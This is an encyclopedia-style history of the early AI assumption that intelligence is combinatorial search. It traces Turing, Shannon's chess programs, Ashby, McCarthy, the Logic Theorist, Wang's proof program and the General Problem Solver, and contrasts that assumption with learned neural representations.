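# Intelligence as Combinatorial Search: The Early AI Assumption, Why It Lasted, and What Learned Models Changed

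## What it means to treat thinking as search

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people. From the late 1940s, many of its founders assumed that thinking is a search through combinations of possibilities until one passes a test. If they were right, choosing a chess move and proving a theorem are the same kind of activity, and a machine with general intelligence (the ability to handle about the same range of problems as people) would above all be very good at searching. The assumption shaped which programs researchers wrote and how soon they expected machines to match people. It lost much of its influence when systems that learn from data overtook programs written by hand, though researchers have since returned to search by combining it with learning.

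The best-known statement of this idea is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's heuristic search hypothesis, which they presented in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. It holds that a symbol system, meaning a machine that stores and rewrites symbolic expressions, solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure".

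### A generator and a test

Newell and Simon defined stating a problem as specifying a test that solutions must pass and a generator that produces candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test, which is usually called generate and test. People have a problem when they would recognise a solution but cannot immediately produce one.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. The generator is a hand turning the dials, and the test is whether the door opens. There are 100^10 combinations, and a blind search would on average go through half of them, some 50 billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries on each, and open the door after about 500. The defect leaves the number of combinations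 unchanged but lets the burglar detect partial success.

Simon concluded from examples of this kind that human problem solving involves "nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". But a searcher can be selective only if there are clues to where solutions lie. Newell and Simon granted that if solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, no searcher can do better than another except by luck. So the assumption was partly a claim about the world, that the problems people solve usually contain such clues.

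### Why the possibilities multiply

Most problems take a sequence of steps to solve. A problem space is the set of situations a solver can reach and the moves between them. In chess, the situations are board positions and the moves are the legal moves. The branching factor, b, is the average number of moves available in each situation, and the depth, d, is the number of steps the solver looks ahead. The first step has b possibilities, each of those leads to b more, and after d steps there are b^d paths.

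That exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion. With 30 moves per position and a depth of ten, a computer that examined one position every microsecond would need over 18 years, according to *Combinatoric Explosion*, a set of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin. For whole games, Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that there are 10^120 possible continuations from the opening position, and that a machine examining one per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to calculate its first move.

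Making a machine much faster lets it search only a few moves deeper. The University of Washington's *A Computer Can Solve Chess, Not* gives an average b of 35 for chess. If each player's turn counts as one move, a machine that can examine N paths reaches the depth d at which 35^d = N, so d = ln N / ln 35. A machine 100 times faster can therefore search deeper by ln 100 / ln 35, or about 1.3 moves, and one a million times faster gains fewer than four.

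Now leave the machine alone and give it a rule that keeps only the seven most promising of the 35 moves at each turn. The number of paths falls from 35^d to 7^d, a saving of 5^d:

| Moves ahead | Paths with all 35 moves | Paths with 7 moves kept | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 49 | 25 times |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,401 | 625 times |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 117,649 | 15,625 times |

Extra speed adds the same 1.3 moves at any depth, while the rule adds more moves the deeper the search goes. A machine with just enough time to search the full four-move tree could use the rule to look a little over seven moves ahead.

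The figure of seven comes from Alex Bernstein's 1957 chess program, which considered the seven most plausible moves in each position and searched four moves deep. It took around 8 minutes per move, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. At the same speed per path, searching the full tree to that depth would have taken about three and a half days per move. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), a survey of the young field, Minsky drew the general lesson that "we cannot expect improvements in 'hardware' alone to solve all our problems".

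### Heuristics and evaluation functions

Bernstein's rule for picking seven moves is a heuristic, a rule that usually shortens a search but does not guarantee a solution. The rule drew on chess lore, and the program never considered a winning move if it ranked eighth. Simon had found the word "heuristic" in the mathematician George Polya's *How to Solve It* (1945), and in his memoir of Newell for the National Academy of Sciences he described it as "the art of guided search". Minsky used the word more broadly, for any trick that makes a problem-solver more efficient, and warned readers not to treat "heuristic" as the opposite of "foolproof".

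A chess program also needs a way to judge the positions where it stops, since it can almost never play on to checkmate. An evaluation function does this by scoring how promising a situation is without searching to the end. Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, has an exact one. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column holds an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a losing position. No exact formula is known for chess, so Shannon offered a rough one. Each side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, loses half a point for each weak pawn, and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move open to it. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra knight and an extra pawn, and White has one more weak pawn but eight more legal moves, the score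 is 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.8, or 1.3 in White's favour.

The search then works backwards from these scores. In Shannon's small illustration, White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to positions worth +1, −7 and −6. White therefore plays the first. The scores mean little in the middle of an exchange, because a side that has just captured a queen looks nine points ahead until the opponent recaptures. Shannon therefore wanted programs to apply the formula only in quiet positions, and to work through the captures move by move.

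### How a representation can remove a search

A representation is the form in which a system encodes a problem. It determines what the system can detect and how much it must search. A good representation sometimes makes search unnecessary.

The standard example is the mutilated checkerboard. A checkerboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cover it exactly. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A solver who considers only squares and placements has to try arrangements, which Newell and Simon said would take "(literally) heavenly patience". But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 squares of each, and the covering is impossible.

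John McCarthy, another founder of the field, conjectured in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures* (1964) that the theorem-proving programs of the time would have great difficulty solving this puzzle. The puzzle is easy to state in first-order logic, the notation those programs used, but the counting argument is hard to translate into it. In *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999), McCarthy showed that an elementary encoding can express where each domino lies, but not the colour of a square or how many squares share a property. A program that searches within that vocabulary will not find the short proof, however long it runs. McCarthy proposed calling a solution creative when it uses concepts that appear in neither the statement of the problem nor the general knowledge around it.

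The mathematician Shmuel Winograd found a proof that uses only odd and even numbers instead of colour, and McCarthy counted it as creative too. The top row has seven squares. Dominoes lying flat in that row cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must extend down into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares to fill there, and the same reasoning applies down to the bottom of the board. An odd number of dominoes therefore crosses each of the seven boundaries between rows, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. By the same argument, the total number of horizontal dominoes is odd. The two totals must add up to an even number, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes.

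The remark about heavenly patience was too pessimistic for the ordinary board. A program by Mark Stickel encoded the puzzle in 256 true-or-false variables, one for each square and direction, and proved the covering impossible without any concept of colour. McCarthy reported that this took 80.3 seconds, and 5.3 seconds on a 1990s personal computer. The worry is justified for larger boards, and the puzzle is still a standard challenge for automated provers. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, note that in the plain encoding any proof by resolution, the basic rule of such provers, must grow exponentially with the size of the board. Compact proofs exist if the prover can introduce new variables that stand for new concepts.

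A program has to get the right representation from somewhere. Newell and Simon conceded that they had perhaps only "displaced the search" from a space of solutions to a space of representations, and they called that space largely unexplored. A person had chosen the encoding in the checkerboard programs, as in Bernstein's and Shannon's work on chess.

A learned representation is an encoding that a system acquires from data or experience rather than from a programmer. The systems that do this best are neural networks, programs made of many simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. They are usually trained by gradient descent. The training program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each adjustable number would reduce the error. It changes all the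 numbers slightly in those directions and repeats the process with more examples, often millions of times. When a network is trained to predict the winner from a chess position, no programmer specifies that a queen is worth nine pawns. The values the network computes between input and output come to encode whatever helps the prediction. Some may correspond to ideas chess players use, such as king safety, while others may have no name.

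### Three processes that share a name

Researchers use the word "search" for three processes, and arguments about whether intelligence is search often slide between them.

In run-time search, a system explores candidate solutions while working on a particular problem. Bernstein's program did this at every move, and the burglar does it at the safe.

Training can also be described as search, through the possible settings of a network's parameters for one that gives little error. In 1961 Minsky already discussed "hill-climbing" under the heading of search. In hill-climbing, a program varies the parameters a little, finds the direction in which performance improves most, takes a step that way and repeats. Gradient descent applies the same idea to reducing error and uses calculus to find the direction. Minsky liked hill-climbing because the effort of finding the direction grows only in proportion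 to the number of parameters. But he doubted that it would get far on hard problems, because he thought most small changes there make no difference and a few make a sudden large one. A network trained in this way may afterwards answer in a single pass, without comparing any candidates.

In program search the candidates are whole programs, and the test is whether a program does its job. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, set an AI coding agent to write programs for the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The agent wrote a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas, measured its speed and revised it, at an average cost of $37. Many of the solvers skip the usual run-time search and recover structure that the encoding had hidden. One, for example, recognises formulas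 about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves by counting that the rows cannot hold them all. On average the specialists outperformed competition-winning general-purpose solvers by a factor of five.

The founders of AI held that solving a problem consists of generating and testing possible solutions (run-time search), and some hoped to reach general intelligence by searching among programs (program search). Calling training "search" as well can make their assumption true by definition, because any process that improves something by some measure would then count as search, and no result could disprove the assumption.

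Newell and Simon counted even routine algebra as search. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a pupil subtracts CX from both sides, subtracts B, and divides by A − C, considering no alternatives and making no errors. They described this as search with a branching factor of one, though they allowed that the example might seem "unusual, even pathological". By that standard, a network that answers in a single pass is also searching. Yet they insisted that their hypothesis rested on evidence and had no formal proof, so it should be defined in a way that evidence could contradict. Under a stricter definition, a system searches only if it generates alternatives on the way to an answer and rejects some of them. Bernstein's chess program, which evaluates up to 2,401 paths per move, meets this definition, but the algebra pupil does not.

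A defender of the search view can reply that a trained network rejected poor options earlier, during training. The reply has some merit, since Simon himself named previous experience as a source of selectivity, one that can eliminate trial and error when a new problem resembles an old one. But forecasts depend heavily on when the work happens. Someone who expects intelligence to come from run-time search will watch the branching factor and look for better heuristics, because the number of possibilities can explode again with every hard problem. If they expect it to come from training, they will ask how much data and computing power the training needs, and that work is mostly done once, before the first problem arrives.

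## From Turing's account of search to the first proof-finding program, 1948 to 1956

In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for the National Physical Laboratory, the British government institute where he had designed a computer. In 1936 he had described the universal machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any procedure that can be written as exact instructions. He wrote in the report that such a machine had discipline but that intelligence also required initiative, which he defined only as whatever intelligence needs beyond discipline. He then used search to explain how a machine might acquire initiative.

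### "Find a number n such that"

Turing thought that solving a problem that requires initiative typically means finding a number n with some stated property. This form covers far more than arithmetic, because a computer stores a program as a string of binary digits, which is also a number. Finding a program that calculates some function within a minute therefore means finding a number n such that program n does so. Turing suggested assuming that every problem reduces to this form, and reconsidering when an obvious exception turned up.

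The crudest method tests 1, 2, 3 and so on until a number passes. Turing estimated that in a search for a program, the right number usually lies between 2^1000 and 2^1,000,000. The exponents are program lengths in binary digits. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 digits, and each further digit doubles the count. Since 2^1000 is about 10^301, a machine that tested a million candidates a second would take about 3 × 10^287 years to reach it.

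Turing proposed a quicker way to solve some problems. A programmer would give the computer a system of logic, such as that of *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms. The rules of a logic determine which steps are legal but not which one to take. The computer would run through the possible choices in order until it proved a theorem that supplied the answer. Turing pointed out that this replaces a search through values of n with a search through proofs. He expected real problem solving to mix several such searches, which he called intellectual searches and defined as "searches carried out by brains for combinations with particular properties".

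Turing's evidence came from evolution, which he described as a search for combinations of genes that help their owners survive. He wrote that its success confirmed to some extent that intellectual activity consists mainly of search. This is weak evidence, because evolution shows that a search can produce creatures that think, but those creatures need not think by searching. Turing also described a cultural search, in which a community looks for new techniques. Each person spends about twenty years absorbing what others have found and then perhaps adds a little. If so, much of what an educated person can do depends on other people's searches.

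The same report contains a different proposal, the unorganised machine, which is a network of simple on-off units connected at random. In one version, a trainer can open or block each connection to make the network do a particular job. Turing suggested that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine. Another version starts with gaps in its table of instructions. When it reaches a gap, it picks an action at random and records it provisionally. A "pleasure" signal from the trainer makes the provisional entries permanent, and a "pain" signal cancels them.

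Turing trained an unorganised machine on paper and found the result a little disappointing, because his procedure had too little in common with the way people teach children. Better experiments were too laborious without an electronic computer. He recommended trying both to add initiative to a programmed machine and to train an unorganised one, and other researchers built trainable machines during the 1950s. Even his account of training relied on trial and error. When someone at a Manchester seminar in 1949 asked whether a machine could be given a purpose, he replied that trial-and-error methods could do it, according to notes published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*.

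The laboratory never published the report, which first appeared in print in 1968. The report is therefore unlikely to have had much direct influence on the American programs of the 1950s.

### Shannon's two ways to search a game

Chess was the first detailed test case for the search view. According to the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists*, Turing designed a chess program in 1947 and tested it by working through its instructions himself with paper and pencil. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chose chess because it has exact rules and an exact goal, and because people generally think that playing it well takes thought. He wrote that if a machine played well, people would have to either admit that machines could think or narrow their definition of thinking.

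Shannon based his figure of 10^120 possible continuations on a typical position having about 30 legal moves, so that one move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120. He considered this conservative, since players usually resign well before checkmate and a machine would have to calculate to the end. His estimate of "over 10^90 years" was even more cautious, since the calculation would take about 3 × 10^106 years at the speed he assumed. Looking up each move in a dictionary of positions would not help either, because he estimated that there were about 10^43 positions.

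A machine therefore has to stop early and judge the positions it reaches. Shannon distinguished two strategies. A type A program examines every legal move to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side produces about a billion positions. Evaluating each in a microsecond would take over 16 minutes per move. He thought the program would still play badly because it would stop at exactly three moves, even in the middle of an exchange or with a king in check.

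A type B program follows only plausible moves, and stops when the position is quiet. Shannon specified two functions for it. One determines whether a position is quiet enough to evaluate, for instance by checking whether any piece is under attack from a piece of lower value. The other scores how worthwhile each move is to explore. Checks, captures, other attacking moves and developing moves score high, defensive moves score in the middle, and all others score low. The required score rises as the search goes deeper. This filter can discard a strong move that looks bad at first, such as a sacrifice, and Bernstein's type B program ran that risk.

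The case for type B rested partly on what strong players do. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. In the experiment Shannon described, a master considered 44 positions across 16 variations. A type A program looking three moves ahead would examine over 20 million times as many positions and, in Shannon's opinion, play worse.

Shannon expected computers to rely more on brute calculation than people do, with some selection added, because they were fast and accurate but poor at recognition. A chess master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, and recognising one of them directs the master's calculation. Shannon thought that building this knowledge into a program would make it much more efficient, but a programmer would have to define each situation exactly, with all its exceptions, which would require a formidable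 analysis of the game. He said his design's chief weakness was that it could not learn. He suggested a second program that would adjust the numbers in the evaluation function according to the results of games, though he thought the methods proposed by then were not very practical. The choice between types A and B divided chess programmers for decades.

### Selection and inversion

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, took generate and test to an extreme, arguing that generating answers is easy because any random process will eventually produce all of them. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50, about one random string in 2^73 would be the equation. Ashby calculated that the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a binary code, produce it more than 100,000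 times a second. A child who doodles may also write it, along with many false equations. Learning mathematics makes the child less productive but more selective, and Ashby regarded this selectivity as intelligence.

He used this to answer the objection that a machine can select only what its designer has already selected. Suppose a man decides to telephone a plumber called Green rather than one called Brown, which is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits. The small selection has set off a larger one, much as a stoker shovelling coal sets off the power of a steam engine. In the same way, a designer could specify what counts as a solution and leave the machine to find it. Ashby had built a small demonstration, the homeostat, from four units that disturbed one another. If the needles on the units failed to settle at their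 central positions, the machine kept switching among about 300,000 random combinations of settings until they did.

The scheme runs into the combinatorial explosion as answers get longer. At the rate Ashby gave for 13 symbols, the same air would spell out a particular 26-symbol message about once in four billion years. Random generation can in principle produce every answer, so almost all the difficulty lies in producing the right one soon enough.

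McCarthy's paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, in the same 1956 volume as Ashby's, is about that difficulty. McCarthy called a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms a correct solution in a finite number of steps. A Turing machine, the kind of idealised computer that Turing had described in 1936, can carry out any such test. If f(n) is the machine's result when it tests candidate n, then solving the problem means inverting f, or finding an n for which f(n) equals the wanted result r. For example, if the machine checks proofs of a conjecture and prints 1 for a valid one, inverting f for the result 1 means finding a proof.

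A machine can always search for a solution by enumerating candidates and testing each one, but some tests never finish, and no general method identifies them in advance. The machine must therefore run a few candidates for a few steps each, then more candidates for more steps, so that it never gets stuck on one. It will find a solution if there is one, but otherwise it will run forever. McCarthy compared the procedure to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays in some order. More elaborate orderings helped somewhat, but none had a "concept of partial success", so a failed test gave no sign of whether the candidate was partly right.

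McCarthy wrote most of the paper in 1952, and in a commentary thirty years later he recalled that the idea had not seemed promising even then. It used no facts about the world or the subject of the problem, while he spent most of his time thinking about methods that did. He also doubted that every worthwhile problem was well-defined. A problem is not well-defined if many answers are more or less satisfactory and nobody can tell in reasonable time whether a given one can be improved. Turing had been prepared to wait for exceptions of this kind. The definition was still useful, and it reappears in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester wrote in 1955 to raise money for the workshop that gave the field its name. They noted that trying all possible answers in order would solve any well-defined problem,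 but inefficiently, and called for a theory to measure the inefficiency.

### How the Logic Theorist worked

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had by then begun work on a program that could detect when it was getting closer to a proof. The Logic Theorist looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, much as Turing had suggested. It relied on heuristics similar to those Newell and Simon had observed in people. *The Logic Theory Machine*, their 1956 report specifying the program, contrasts it with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily ran. Shaw got it running on the JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California.

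Many writers have called the Logic Theorist the first AI program, though Popular Science notes that people disputed the description then and still do. An earlier program had already proved a theorem. In 1954 the logician Martin Davis programmed a computer with a procedure that decides statements about the addition of whole numbers, and it proved that the sum of two even numbers is even. Given enough time, Davis's procedure would settle any such statement, whereas the Logic Theorist searched for a proof with no guarantee of finding one.

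Its subject was the propositional calculus, the part of logic that deals with whole statements and the words that join them. Below, ¬p means "not p", p ∨ q means "p or q", and p → q means "if p then q", which *Principia* defines as ¬p ∨ q. The program started from five axioms:

| Number in *Principia* | Axiom |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | (p ∨ p) → p |
| 1.3 | p → (q ∨ p) |
| 1.4 | (p ∨ q) → (q ∨ p) |
| 1.5 | (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) → (q ∨ (p ∨ r)) |
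| 1.6 | (p → q) → ((r ∨ p) → (r ∨ q)) |

Three rules of inference produce new theorems from these. Substitution puts any expression in place of a letter everywhere the letter occurs. Replacement exchanges a connective for its definition, so that ¬p ∨ q becomes p → q or the reverse. Detachment derives B from two theorems of the forms A and A → B.

A program that applied these rules forwards would have infinitely many moves at the first step, because any expression can replace a letter. The Logic Theorist avoided this by working backwards from the theorem to be proved. It compared this goal with an axiom or an earlier theorem and used a short calculation to find the substitution, if any, that would make them match. Before making this comparison, it counted features of each expression, such as the number of different letters, and skipped theorems whose counts differed from those of the goal.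 This quick check was a measure of partial success of the kind McCarthy had found missing.

Theorem 2.01 shows the process at its simplest. The goal is (p → ¬p) → ¬p, which means that if a statement implies its own denial, it is false. Axiom 1.2, (p ∨ p) → p, has a similar shape, with one letter appearing twice on the left and once on the right. Substituting ¬p for p in the axiom gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. By the definition of "if", ¬p ∨ ¬p is the same as p → ¬p, and replacing the first with the second gives the goal. The program found this proof in about ten seconds.

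Most theorems do not follow from a single axiom in this way, so the program also had methods that replaced the goal with a new one. To prove B by detachment, it looked for a known theorem of the form A → B and made A the new goal. To prove A → C by chaining, it looked for either a known theorem A → B, which left B → C to prove, or a known theorem B → C, which left A → B. It immediately tried to prove each new goal by substitution. If that failed, it put the goal on a list, which it returned to after trying all its methods on the original theorem.

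The proof of theorem 2.45, ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, takes one such exchange. An earlier theorem, 2.16, is (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p). Its right-hand side matches the goal if p ∨ q replaces q. By detachment, the program then only has to prove the corresponding left-hand side, p → (p ∨ q). That is theorem 2.2, which was already in memory, so the proof is complete. The program took 12 minutes to find this proof, which a person can check in a few seconds.

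Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia*, in order, and let it use whatever it had already proved. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) reports that it proved 38 of them. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The time rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each additional step in a proof. In most of the 14 failures, the program ran out of time or memory. On theorem 2.31, (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) → ((p ∨ q) ∨ r), it reported failure after 23 minutes. Its inventors knew of one theorem that its methods could never prove, and suspected that there was another. The program also unexpectedly found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

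### The British Museum algorithm

To show what the heuristics contributed, Newell, Shaw and Simon compared the program with an exhaustive method that starts with the axioms, derives everything that follows in one step, then everything that follows in two, and continues until it reaches the theorem to be proved. They named it the British Museum algorithm because it seemed to them about as sensible as seating monkeys at typewriters to reproduce the museum's books. The algorithm will eventually find a proof if one exists, but they estimated that it could need hundreds of thousands of years of computing to prove the chapter's theorems, and thousands for theorem 2.45 alone.

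The algorithm uses the goal only to check whether it has finished, while the Logic Theorist uses it at every step to decide what to try next. This can cut the time needed from thousands of years to 12 minutes, at least when both programs work with the same axioms and rules. The comparison doesn't show whether another systematic method would do better than either.

### Wang's algorithm

The logician Hao Wang had one. In the summer of 1958 he wrote three programs for the IBM 704, a large commercial computer, and he described them in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). The one that dealt with the propositional calculus used no heuristics at all:

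| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.45 | proved in 12 minutes | proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | failed after 23 minutes | proved in about 6 seconds |
| The 52 theorems | proved 38 | proved all in under 5 minutes |

Wang's program spent most of its reported running time reading punched cards and printing. Excluding that, it proved the 52 theorems in less than half a minute and theorem 2.45 in less than a quarter of a second. It proved all of the roughly 220 propositions in the first five chapters of *Principia*, including the axioms, in under three minutes of calculation. The IBM 704 was faster than the JOHNNIAC, but not nearly enough to explain a difference this large.

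The advantage came from a different representation, one that Wang adapted from work that Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen had done around 1930. Each line of a proof has two sides, a list of statements to assume and a list of statements of which at least one must follow. The program takes the first connective it meets and removes it by a fixed rule. There are ten such rules, two for each of five connectives. A line with no connectives left is valid if the same letter appears on both sides. For theorem 2.45 the work looks like this:

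| Step | Assume | At least one must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬(p ∨ q) | ¬p |
| 1 | nothing | ¬p, p ∨ q |
| 2 | p | p ∨ q |
| 3 | p | p, q |

The first two steps each remove a "not" by moving its statement to the other side, and the third splits "p or q" into its parts. Since p now stands on both sides, the theorem is proved. Some rules produce two lines, and the program must then prove both. But the new lines together are always equivalent to the old one, so no step can make a provable theorem unprovable. The program never has to choose between moves or undo one. If the formula is not a theorem, the program ends with a line that shows why.

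The Logic Theorist's greatest disadvantage compared with Wang's program was its use of detachment. To prove B from A and A → B, a program has to come up with A, and nothing in B determines what A should be. Herbrand and Gentzen had shown that logic can do without this kind of inference, so that no step of a proof needs to be more complex than its conclusion. Wang's program could therefore prove a theorem by breaking it into parts, without having to invent any formulas. It hardly searched at all under the stricter definition of search, which requires a system to generate alternatives and reject some of them.

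It was still subject to exponential growth, since a formula with k connectives can take up to 2^(k+1) − 1 lines. One example with 13 occurrences of "if and only if" needed about 16,000 lines and nearly half an hour of computing, and each further occurrence would have doubled that. The theorems in *Principia* are short enough that this growth does not matter.

Another of Wang's programs ran into Ashby's problem, that generating is easy and selecting is hard. It formed formulas and kept the theorems that passed a few crude tests for triviality. Its test for whether a formula was a theorem was excellent, but it had almost no way to tell whether a theorem was worth having. In an hour it could form and test about 14,000 formulas and store about 1,000 theorems. After a few hours it had stored so many that Wang did not attempt to analyse them.

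### What the comparison settled

Wang expected people to call the comparison unfair because the two approaches were so different, but he thought it exposed "a fundamental inadequacy" in Newell, Shaw and Simon's approach. He wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that they had failed to kill the chicken even with theirs. He also objected to the British Museum algorithm as a standard, because anyone can make heuristics look good by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm.

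Better algorithms were already known. A truth table decides whether any formula of the propositional calculus is always true by trying every combination of true and false for its variables, which takes four rows for theorem 2.45. Newell, Shaw and Simon had rejected truth tables because they do not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Wang's program produced output that a reader can follow line by line, and he saw no reason to count it as less of a proof.

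Their better defence is that they had wanted to find out how people discover proofs, a position they had taken before Wang's paper appeared. The abstract of *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* describes the program as a way to learn how it is possible to solve difficult problems. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) went further and treated a program as a theory of behaviour. The program explains what a person does if it generates the same behaviour from simple processes, and it makes detailed predictions that an experimenter can check. A faster method does not help to explain behaviour if nobody follows it. For example, a student who meets theorem 2.45 for the first time does not know Gentzen's rules, and may well look for an earlier result that resembles it.

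That defence supports the Logic Theorist as psychology, but is somewhat weaker for the Logic Theorist as a way to get theorems proved by machine. In the propositional calculus, Wang's choice of representation did more for that aim than all the heuristics. It was less clear how far this held elsewhere. No procedure can decide every formula of the predicate calculus, which adds "all" and "some", yet Wang's third program proved about 85% of the more than 150 theorems in the next five chapters of *Principia* in about an hour. He was surprised to find that every one of them belonged to a part of the predicate calculus that does have a decision procedure. He accepted that partial strategies might be useful where no efficient general algorithm existed, as in number theory, and wanted to leave the argument about them until someone had such a case to work on. When he lectured on his results in July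 1960, The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* quoted him as calling them "slight so far, but better than I expected".

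## The General Problem Solver and the forecasts of 1957 to 1973

The Logic Theorist could only do logic, because Newell, Shaw and Simon had built its methods around one logical system. In 1957 they began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept the method of solving problems separate from the description of any particular task. In principle, a user could describe a new task in the right form without changing the rest of the program. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gave an early account of GPS.

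### Finding a difference and reducing it

GPS used a method called means-ends analysis. Two of Newell's former students, Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, explain it with a journey from a university in Pittsburgh to an office in California:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and find the most important difference. The traveller is more than 2,000 miles from the office.
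2. Look up an operator, meaning a type of move, that reduces this kind of difference. For long distances, the operator is flying.
3. Apply the operator if possible. If something prevents this, make removing the obstacle a new goal. The traveller has no ticket and is not at an airport.
4. Treat the new goal in the same way, then return to the original one.

The program chose an operator for its effect on the difference before checking whether the operator could be applied. That is why it worked on getting to the airport, even though this does little by itself to reduce the distance to California.

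A short logic puzzle shows the method at work. The task is to turn R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, where ∧ means "and". Among the permitted moves are swapping the two sides of an "and" or an "or", and rewriting A → B as ¬A ∨ B. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an online summary of the program, reproduces part of its record on this puzzle. The successful moves were:

| Expression reached | Difference from the goal | Move |
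|---|---|---|
| R ∧ (¬P → Q) | The two halves are in the wrong order | Swap the sides of ∧ |
| (¬P → Q) ∧ R | The left half has → instead of ∨ | Rewrite → as ∨ |
| (P ∨ Q) ∧ R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the sides of ∨ |
| (Q ∨ P) ∧ R | None | |

GPS made one false start. To get rid of the arrow, it first tried a rule that exchanges A ∨ B for ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B). That rule needs an "or" to work on, so the program set itself the subgoal of turning the arrow into an "or". It then rejected the subgoal because it was no easier than the problem it was meant to help solve. Without this check, the program could have kept setting subgoals forever.

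### Eleven tasks and one good calculus student

In *GPS*, a book based on a 1966 thesis, Ernst and Newell (1969) examined how general the program was. They gave it eleven kinds of task, including the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, measuring water with jugs, simple integrals, parsing sentences and continuing a series of letters. One task, crossing each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, had no solution. Leonhard Euler had proved this in the eighteenth century by counting the bridges that meet at each piece of land, whereas a program that searches through possible walks can at best fail to find one that works.

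This was a wide range for a single program in the 1960s, but the examples were small. For each task, someone also had to write out the possible states, the operators, the differences that mattered and which differences were hardest to remove. Ernst and Newell found that generality and power conflicted, because an encoding loose enough to fit many tasks gave the program's methods less structure to work with. Laird and Rosenbloom add that GPS never dealt with which operators and aspects of a situation belong in the problem space, although they consider this a key insight in solving any problem. Its subroutines also tended to keep going deeper into one line of attack, because they had no information about the wider problem.

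A program limited to one subject could do much better. In 1961 James Slagle, a doctoral student at MIT, completed SAINT, which solved integration problems from freshman calculus. SAINT first compared an integral with a table of standard forms. If nothing matched, it made any simplification that was always safe, such as moving a constant outside the integral. It tried heuristic moves, such as substitutions, only after these steps, and it worked next on whichever of the resulting integrals had the fewest functions nested inside one another.

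One of Slagle's examples was the integral of x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2). Substituting x = sin y turns this into the integral of tan⁴y. There are several ways to continue. Substituting u = tan(y/2) gives 32u⁴/((1 + u²)(1 − u²)⁴), which is more complicated than the original. Substituting z = tan y gives z⁴/(1 + z²), which equals z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²), and each of these terms has a standard integral. Integrating them gives z³/3 − z + arctan z, which is then converted back to x. Slagle reported that SAINT solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT's final examinations in an average of two minutes each, performing at about the level of a good freshman.

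SAINT was good evidence that heuristic search could do work people find intellectually demanding. But in 1967 another MIT student, Joel Moses, finished SIN, a program that solved most of SAINT's problems in under a second each. SIN usually identified the type of integral and applied a method suited to it, with very little search. As with Wang's logic program, a better analysis of the subject had replaced much of the trial and error.

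### People thinking aloud

Newell and Simon also wanted GPS to be a theory of how people think. They asked people to talk while solving puzzles, transcribed the speech and coded the decisions by hand. American psychologists at the time distrusted reports of inner experience. In their 1958 paper on human problem solving, Newell and colleagues replied that thinking aloud is behaviour, just as circling an answer on a test is. The researcher has to work out which process could have produced the words.

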